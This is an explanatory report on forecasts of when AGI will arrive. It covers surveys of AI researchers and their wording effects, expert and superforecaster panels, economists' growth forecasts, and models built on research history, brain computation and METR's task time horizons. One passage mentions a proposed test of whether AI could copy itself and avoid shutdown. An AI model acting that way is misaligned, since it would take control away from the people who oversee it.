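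Carelessness certainly occurs, but it does not easily explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In the fixed-probabilities wording, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years because a few people wrote enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never". Such outliers barely affect the medians, which are 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Careless answers would also scatter in both directions, but the gap has had the same sign in every wave from 2016 to 2023. Respondents may still have missed the conflict, because they probably did not see both questions.

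Several of these causes may be at work. The random assignment shows that the definition, preceding questions and disruption clause together change the answers, but not how much each one contributes. AI Impacts could separate their effects by, for example, dropping the four occupations for half the FAOL group.

The FAOL date is also unstable because respondents are divided. For years around 2080 to 2100, Adamczewski found one large group with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one. The average probability rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in the 2110s, or about half a percentage point a year, so raising it by five points would move the date about a decade earlier. The HLMI average rises more than three times as fast between 20% and 50%, so its date is less sensitive. News reports and other researchers have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, although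 the survey gives no reason to think it is better. Adamczewski's summary combines both questions and reaches 50% in 2073.

### What a change between waves can mean

The forecast HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have answered, since each wave invites whoever published in the previous year and the 2023 wave added four venues.

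Question wording cannot explain why the forecasts shortened between 2022 and 2023. Wording shifts the date in every wave, but the questions were nearly identical in those two years and the two wordings got the same weight each time, so their effect largely cancels when the waves are compared. Even the fixed-years half of the 2023 sample gave a shorter wait (34 years) than the whole 2022 sample (37 years). Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities wording and found it statistically significant (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for FAOL).

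The new venues are also an unlikely cause, since respondents from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML. A different mix of backgrounds would not explain the full 13-year shift either. The largest difference that AI Impacts reported between groups was 11 years, for respondents who studied in Asia. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied there and everybody in the 2023 sample had, the date would have moved by only about 11 years.

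Nobody can rule out a change in the field that does not show up in venue or background. AI was attracting newcomers fast, and people who entered after the success of large language models may have been more optimistic than those already there. Separating the effect of newcomers from that of people changing their minds requires surveying the same individuals again. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 with 49 people who had answered the 2016 survey. The group's combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, while researchers contacted for the first time gave dates much like those of 2016. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant, so it does not prove that they grew more sceptical, but it does show how a stable headline figure can conceal changes among individuals.

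The most natural explanation for the 2023 jump is still that researchers changed their views. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the two waves. The FAOL date also moved 48 years earlier, though much of that shift reflects its flat probability curve. It is less clear what the researchers learned. Of 32 specific tasks in both waves, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date moved by only one year. If one eventful year moved the forecast for all tasks 13 years earlier but the forecasts for specific tasks only one year earlier on average, the long-range forecast cannot have been very firm before.

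Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, researchers in the more recent waves predicted later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. They nevertheless predicted an earlier date for HLMI.

### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If they differ from those who did, the results may describe only researchers who choose to answer surveys about the future of AI. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results by Katja Grace, who leads the survey. The reader argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

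Grace replied to such criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She argues that the response rate is normal for a survey of this size. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and rates of around 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. She also argues that the vague invitation gives people little basis for deciding whether to take part according to their opinions, and that few leave after learning the survey's topic. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

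Her strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. So that figure was not the result of concerned researchers being more likely to respond. But this check is about risk. Someone can expect AGI soon without worrying about it, so a similar check for timelines would have to compare HLMI dates between people with more and less interest in the subject.

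The best evidence on whether non-response skews the dates comes from comparing the backgrounds of those who answered and those who did not. People who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a fully representative sample would give a somewhat earlier date. Even if half of all the researchers had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of the respondents, and correcting for this would move the date by only about a year. Women responded at 66% of the average rate, but they are only about a tenth of the population.

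Non-respondents' backgrounds are easy to look up, but there is no record of whether their opinions kept them from answering. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which roughly 10% of non-respondents, or about 8.5% of everyone invited, appeared to have declined because of their views, though she thinks a share that high is unlikely. Suppose all of them gave HLMI no chance for many decades, and the other non-respondents thought like the respondents. The true average would then reach 50% when the respondents' average reached about 55%, which would be two to ten years after 2047, given how steeply the curve rises on either side of that year. This is close to the worst case for that share of refusals. The delay would matter to someone who cared about the exact year, but it is shorter than the 17-year gap between the two wordings.

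Sarma and colleagues raise a different concern, that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. A higher response rate would not help, because part of the selection happens long before any invitation, when people decide whether AI is promising enough to make a career of. We don't know how much this shifts the forecast dates, and the survey has no comparison group, such as computer scientists who decided against a career in AI.

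### How much the wording effects take away

Across the four versions of the question, the median chance that machines could outperform people at all work within 20 years ranges from 2% to 50%. Within ten years, it is at least 10% for the HLMI questions but 0% for the FAOL question in its fixed-years wording. Any single year quoted from the survey therefore depends on choices about the questionnaire that are hard to defend as the only right ones. Averaging the versions doesn't remove the problem, because the average depends on how many versions of each kind the organisers included.

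The same experiments don't show that the researchers were guessing at random. Random answers would not produce the same wording effect in 2016, 2022 and 2023, or shift in the same direction for HLMI and FAOL when AI visibly improved. The survey is better evidence of how expectations change over time than of when either milestone will arrive, because the questions stay the same. It is also fair evidence that most researchers are uncertain, since the answers to both HLMI wordings allow for arrival within a decade and for a wait of more than 40 years.

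In a third type of question, AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate forward gives a median of 19 years until the area reaches human level, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This favours the earlier date, but less than it seems to, because reaching human level in one area is easier than doing so in all of them. However, 19 years may be too long because the calculation assumes a constant rate of progress, and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, against 17% who said the first.

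Wording also doesn't explain most of the disagreement between individuals. Among people who were all asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, the answers at the 15th and 85th percentiles were 7 and 50 years away, a sevenfold range, compared with a twofold difference between the two wordings. The researchers seem only partly aware of how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked how much their views on when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

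Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, who may lack general forecasting skills and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire and cannot hear colleagues' reasons or revise their answers.

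## Panels that compare experts, economists and trained forecasters

A single 15-minute survey reveals little about why researchers chose their dates or whether they would choose them again. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to find out both. The institute surveys the same people about once a month, asks them to explain their answers and pays prizes for accuracy. The panel includes AI researchers, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public, so the institute can also check whether forecasts differ by profession.

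### Recruiting and paying the panel

To find people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, the institute drew up lists from citation counts, top-rated conference papers, the staff of AI companies and think tanks, and *TIME* magazine's selections of influential people in AI. It also let panelists recommend others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

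Of the 4,013 experts on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. That is about half the response rate of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though LEAP asks for a much larger commitment. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, were overrepresented, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI companies were underrepresented, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents.

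Murphy and colleagues corrected for this with raking, a standard technique in opinion polling. They gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups until the panel matched the invitation list on age, gender, continent, education, experience and both of these affiliations. The main results hardly changed. But raking can't correct for people who declined because of their opinions if their backgrounds resemble those of the people who accepted.

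Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters earn $1,000. There are also prizes for accuracy, with scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward people for stating what they really believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

In their written explanations, some experts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought that progress over the past three years had been immense and that highly autonomous systems could follow within five. Better question wording would not remove this disagreement, because both experts accept the same evidence but extrapolate from it differently.

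### Dates from the eighth survey

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth survey wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The experts' conditional median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. That three-year gap is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates, 2039 and 2065.

The panelists expected much faster progress in software. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Experts and superforecasters therefore both expect about 20 years between this milestone and AGI. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that automates programming to speed up AI research,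 which would shorten that interval to a few years at most. This disagreement seems to explain much of the difference between their dates and LEAP's.

The institute published these results as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the question it repeated from the first wave asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, not for dates. Panelists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by then on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver uses to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

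Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. This cut the gap between the groups by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Individually, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

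The same people answered both times, so the rise cannot come from new respondents, as it might between waves of the AI Impacts survey. People who dropped out could still have changed their views differently from those who stayed. Respondents probably also moved their AGI dates earlier, because a larger effect by 2040 requires more capable AI by then, but the comparison does not show by how much.

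### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

A panel's forecasts can vary because each member is unsure and because members disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues measured both. For most quantities, panelists gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three values and averaged the curves into a pooled distribution. By the law of total variance, the variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the individuals' variances plus the variance of their means. Across the questions that allowed this calculation, uncertainty within individuals accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%.

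Suppose two panelists, Carla and Dev, forecast the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030. Carla thinks it will be either 10% or 30%, and Dev thinks it will be either 30% or 50%, each with even odds. Each panelist's possible outcomes lie 10 points from their mean, so each forecast has a variance of 10² = 100. Their means, 20% and 40%, also lie 10 points from the joint mean of 30%, which adds another 100. The total variance is 200, half from the panelists' own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

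If Carla and Dev talked until they both expected 30%, but each remained as unsure as before, the variance would fall from 200 to 100 and the standard deviation from about 14 to 10 percentage points. Complete agreement about the central estimate would therefore narrow the overall range by less than a third. But anyone who consulted only Carla would hear a range of 10% to 30% and never learn that Dev thought 50% quite possible.

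The real answers to this question show the same effect on a smaller scale. The typical expert's own middle range ran from 9% to 28%, and the pooled range from about 7% to 35%. Disagreement accounted for 47% of the variance on work hours in 2030, but 59% on the share of drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in the same year. These percentages depend on the shape of the fitted curves, because three values in the middle of a person's range reveal little about the extremes, which have a large effect on the variance.

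The range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's uncertainty about when AGI will arrive and leaves out most of the disagreement between experts. If the half-and-half split between individual uncertainty and disagreement also held for AGI, the pooled range would be about 1.4 times as wide, or 37 years. This is only an illustration, because the 49% figure comes from 2025 questions about other quantities.

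### Forecasting what a panel will say

The answer to LEAP's AGI question depends on a majority vote of the panel, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most colleagues will take five more years to accept it should answer 2045. The institute uses such votes because they give it a result to score even when nobody can settle the underlying question objectively. That advantage mostly disappears for a forecast about 2050, since the institute has committed to running LEAP for only "at least three years".

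The institute's summary adds to the confusion by defining AGI in two ways. Panelists probably used the longer definition in the main text, because the institute links the 80% figure to a majority vote under that definition. A reader who relied on the footnote would think the panel had forecast when AI would beat the best humans at most tasks, regardless of cost, and that no vote was needed.

A question in the first wave caused a longer dispute. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then say each description fit best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

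Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster can expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and still give that candidate an 80% chance of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the report had mixed up: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid", and what share of the panel will pick it.

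In titotal's example, a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel will pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% probability if it isn't, so her forecast for the panel's verdict should be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The same arithmetic applies to vote shares, because LEAP scores these answers by squared error, and the best answer is therefore the probability-weighted average of the shares she expects. If she expected 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, an answer of 23% would mean that she thought rapid progress only about 4% likely. Her answer equals her probability of rapid progress only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

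Few panelists can have done this calculation during the survey, and one respondent, a superforecaster, later said that he had misread the question. Some of the answers are probably plain probabilities and others vote shares, so it is unclear what the 23% measures. The institute's researchers defended asking about a vote on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. One of them, Ezra Karger, added that the report had five main findings, each resting on several pieces of evidence, and that the criticism did not greatly affect the results. According to titotal, that was a fair point, but only a handful of the survey's 18 questions dealt with AI progress broadly. By early December 2025 the researchers had revised the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

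Bouchard also criticised the slow scenario for assuming too much progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000 and argued that offering them as the minimum could pull respondents towards higher forecasts. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

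Bouchard's estimate has since become weaker, at least for software, because GPT-6 Astra reportedly succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours. But the objection about the wording does not depend on that estimate. The institute could measure the wording's effect by randomly giving some panelists a scenario in which AI barely improves, as AI Impacts did when it randomised its wordings. The institute has said that LEAP includes tests of framing.

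### Four months of argument in teams

LEAP panelists do not debate their forecasts. The institute had tried debate in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded them both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

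The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar, who wrote up its AGI forecasts with the institute, gives a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Both dates are for meeting a checklist much like Metaculus's harder one. Another question asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI existed by a given year. Superforecasters said 21% by 2050 and experts said 46%, but by 2100 the figures were 75% and 85%. The groups therefore disagreed much more about the next few decades than about the whole century. At most 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, so their figures are rough.

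Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views through debate, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. In its summary, one team attributed its disagreement about AGI dates to how members used history. Members with earlier dates extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those with later dates pointed to 75 years of AI research in which many optimistic predictions had failed.

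In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find out what divided the two camps. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

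Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. For each question, they estimated the chance of catastrophe if the answer were yes and if it were no. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability, which people often argue about, accounted for even less of the disagreement.

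AGI dates were not the main source of this disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed about risk, so their answers cannot show how common each view is.

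Superforecasters seem to have moved much further since then. In 2022 their median chance of AGI by 2050, with Bostrom as judge, was 21%. The LEAP superforecasters' answers in 2026 imply about 40% by 2047 (half of 80%). The panels, definitions and judges were different, but those differences alone can't easily explain a near doubling for an earlier year. Several years of visible AI progress probably changed more minds than the debates did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated this progress more than anyone else in the tournament.

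### What economists expect capable AI to do

People who agree about AGI dates may still disagree about what AGI will change. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Their final sample, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, contained 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (3%) completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those who did not, and the researchers reweighted the economists' answers for experience and continent.

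They described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 much as LEAP had, but this time asked for the probability of each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists on average gave this scenario 14%, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. Participants then made four forecasts of economic growth, an overall forecast that included their uncertainty about AI and one for each scenario, assuming it happened. The table gives the median overall and rapid-scenario forecasts of annual American GDP growth, with industry and policy participants combined as AI experts.

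| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, where AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects economic growth of only 3.5% two decades later, below the average of about 4% for 1951 to 1973. If transformative AI means a tenfold acceleration of growth, these forecasts imply that it would not arrive by 2050, even if capable AI arrived by 2030. Economists expect larger effects on employment. Their median forecast for the share of adults who are working or looking for work falls from about 62% to 55% by 2050 in the same scenario, and the researchers attribute roughly half of that decline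 to AI.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts of long-run growth and employment varied mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues also found that differences between professions were small compared with those within each profession, as in LEAP's first three waves.

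The table helps explain why beliefs about capability have so little effect on the growth forecasts. Economists expect about one percentage point more growth in the rapid scenario than overall. If one economist gives that scenario a probability 15 percentage points higher than another does, and they otherwise agree, their growth forecasts differ by only about 0.15 points. Economists can disagree far more about growth within the rapid scenario. Their pooled forecasts for the late 2040s under that scenario imply a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year.

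The AI experts still disagree about capability. The middle half of their probabilities for slow progress ran from about 17% to 60%, a wide range for a question about the next five years. That disagreement would matter far more to someone who expected AI to make economic growth explode than it does to most of these economists. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, so their forecasts depend heavily on AI spreading at a similar pace.

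## Forecasting models and the choice of reference class

Anyone who builds a model to forecast when AGI will arrive has to choose a reference class, such as past research projects, the human brain or the recent improvement of AI systems, and extrapolate from it. Economists who expect modest growth from AI compare it with electricity, while the AI Futures Project compares the next two years with the last two. Sarma and colleagues found that models built on trends in computing power centre on the 2030s. Models based on other reference classes give medians from 2027 to beyond the year 3000.

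### Seventy years without AGI

*Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimates how likely AGI should seem to someone who knows only when people began working on it and that they have not yet succeeded. It treats each year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, as one attempt. Every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. The method extends a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

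The forecaster first chooses the chance of success in the first year, written as 1/F. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + F), so the chance of another failure is (n + F − 1)/(n + F). If that year also fails, the chance of failure in the following year is (n + F)/(n + F + 1). When we multiply these chances over m years, each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the chance of no AGI in that time is (n + F − 1)/(n + m + F − 1). This equals one half at the median wait, m = n + F − 1 years.

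At the end of 2026, n is 70. The table gives the results for four first-year chances.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI in the next 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12% | 71 years |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

Davidson favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He based them on how often serious scientific fields achieve ambitious goals, how often a technology transforms work, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open. The 70 failures lower an initial estimate of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370 for next year, but they lower an initial estimate of 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. The starting year also has a proportionally larger effect when the initial estimate is high. If we count from 2012, when deep learning took off, the median wait drops from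 71 years to 15 with F = 2, but only from 369 to 313 with F = 300.

Counting calendar years also gives 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Suppose we count researcher-years instead, and the field's total work since 1956 grows by 10% a year. With F = 2, the median comes when that total has doubled, which takes about 7 years. If we scale F = 300 to keep the same proportion to past effort, the field must do another 5.3 times its past work. That takes about 19 years, compared with 369 when we count calendar years.

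Forecasters can also count doublings of computing power instead of calendar years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards, which makes roughly 64 doublings since 1956. A chance of 1 in 300 per year at the early pace equals 1 in 180 per doubling. At two doublings a year, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 20/263, or 7.6%, three times the calendar figure. The median isn't useful because it lies 243 doublings away, and nobody could build computers 10⁷³ times as powerful as today's.

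Davidson's own versions counted each 1% rise in total research effort, or in the largest training run, as an attempt. Weighing all the versions, he put AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He meant this as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, since the method leaves out everything AI can already do. His own views have since moved a long way from that estimate. In November 2026, he wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised, was improving faster, and would soon fully automate it.

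### Computing power and the brain

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report in 2020 that forecasts when training transformative AI will become affordable. She estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, how fast the price of computation would fall, and how much someone would pay for a single training run. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible in the year when the largest affordable run provides enough computation.

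Nobody knew how much computation was enough, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so her lifetime anchor is around 10²⁴ operations. She estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary ancestry together performed about 10⁴¹. Her other anchors lie mostly between these two. One uses the size of the human genome, and three assume an artificial network about the size of the brain, trained on short, medium or long tasks. She gave the three brain-sized networks 65% of the weight in total, the lifetime anchor 5%, and evolution and the genome 10% each. The last 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were too low. Her median date was about 2050.

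The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ in required computation. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed about every two and a half years, and that the price of computation would halve at about the same rate. Without growth in spending, those two trends would take about 71 years to cover a factor of 10¹⁷. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms for language models halve the requirement about every eight months. At that rate, with the same price trend, the gap would close in about 30 years, so the choice of anchor affects the forecast less when progress is faster.

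In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She now thought that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that such a system might learn mostly from short tasks, which need less computation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2021 that the brain's use of computation is almost no guide to how much a machine needs, because the two work so differently. Defenders replied that the anchors still give rough limits, since evolution found general intelligence by blind search and a deliberate search shouldn't need more computation. That upper limit is too high to help choose between 2030 and 2060. The low anchor, based on the computation a brain performs during childhood, has also been a poor guide to dates. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, some 20 times the raw figure for that anchor, and it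 did not transform the economy. Cotra had given the low anchor little weight, so this is stronger evidence against the anchor than against her median forecast.

A framework built around one training run also fits today's methods less well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that companies apply after the initial training. A modeller can count these techniques as better algorithms, but then has to guess how fast they will improve, and biology doesn't help with that.

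### Extending the time-horizon curve

In 2025 METR introduced a measure that makes AI's own progress the reference class. It hires skilled people to attempt software tasks, records how long they take, and gives each AI the same tasks several times. For each AI it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR calculates an 80% horizon the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes how difficult a task is for people, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. News reports that an AI "can work for 12 hours" therefore misinterpret the figure.

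GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. If the growth continues at a constant rate, the time to reach any threshold is

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon).

A system that starts at 3 hours needs 9.4 doublings to reach 2,000 hours, a full working year. How long that takes depends on which past models the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time.

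| Models that set the trend | Doubling time | Time from 3 hours to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 60 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 40 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 27 months |

These rates differ by a factor of two, even though they come from METR's data on the same task suite, apart from a few of the oldest models. Forecasters who use the whole period assume that the recent speed-up is partly luck or temporary, while those who use only the latest models assume that it reflects a lasting change in how companies train AI.

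The threshold is a matter of judgement too. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for Automated Coder from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. If the horizon starts at 3 hours, Kokotajlo's two revisions together shorten the wait from 60 months to 38, and the faster doubling accounts for about two thirds of the change.

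The newest figures are shorter again. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles every 3.6 months. He does not give a success rate, but METR's headline figures are for 50%. In September, 虎嗅网 reported that the same model could finish tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. The table applies the 3.6-month doubling time to both figures.

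| Starting horizon | One working year (2,000 hours) | Three working years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 20 months, in mid-2028 | 26 months, in early 2029 |
| 70 minutes, September 2026 | 39 months, in late 2029 | 44 months, in spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo's threshold is for 80% reliability, so the lower row is the closer match. But the September figure dates from before METR added much longer tasks to its suite, and the true 80% horizon may have risen since. The two rows differ by about a year and a half, which is more than the two thresholds do.

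Growth might also be faster than exponential. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4 months, a system with a 3-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 25 months and 6,000 hours in 27, and its horizon would become infinite after 40. The date would then depend almost entirely on how quickly the doublings shorten, and hardly at all on the threshold.

### What the curve measures

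Doubts about the curve mostly concern its tasks. METR chose them because a computer can check the results, which isn't true of most jobs. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge all of their work than when automatic tests do. It also compares agents with people who are new to a project, who take longer than people already familiar with it. *Against the METR graph*, in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, objects that people share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the graph covers only software tasks.

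The measured horizon depends heavily on the set of tasks. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks with results that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, it was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. The longest and shortest of these horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or about 20 months of progress at the current rate.

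METR's update of 20 November 2026 supports this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks, and they describe these abilities in the rest of the title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies improve their models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but poorly when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. It is hard to tell quickly whether a new research direction is a good one, and choosing such directions is one of the abilities that the earliest AGI dates depend on.

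Very long tasks are also hard to measure. In the January version of the suite, people had attempted only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the rest. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Timing one person on a 2,000-hour task would take a working year, so any forecast that relies on a threshold that long goes far beyond what anyone has measured.

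Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. No known scale of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether going from a horizon of 4 minutes to 8 is as large an improvement as going from one week to two. The claim that AI is "improving exponentially" therefore depends partly on the chosen unit. This weakens general claims about the speed of progress more than it weakens forecasts of a date. A forecaster who knew the horizon at which AI could replace programmers would only need the curve to continue that far, even if its steps were unequal, but nobody knows that horizon.

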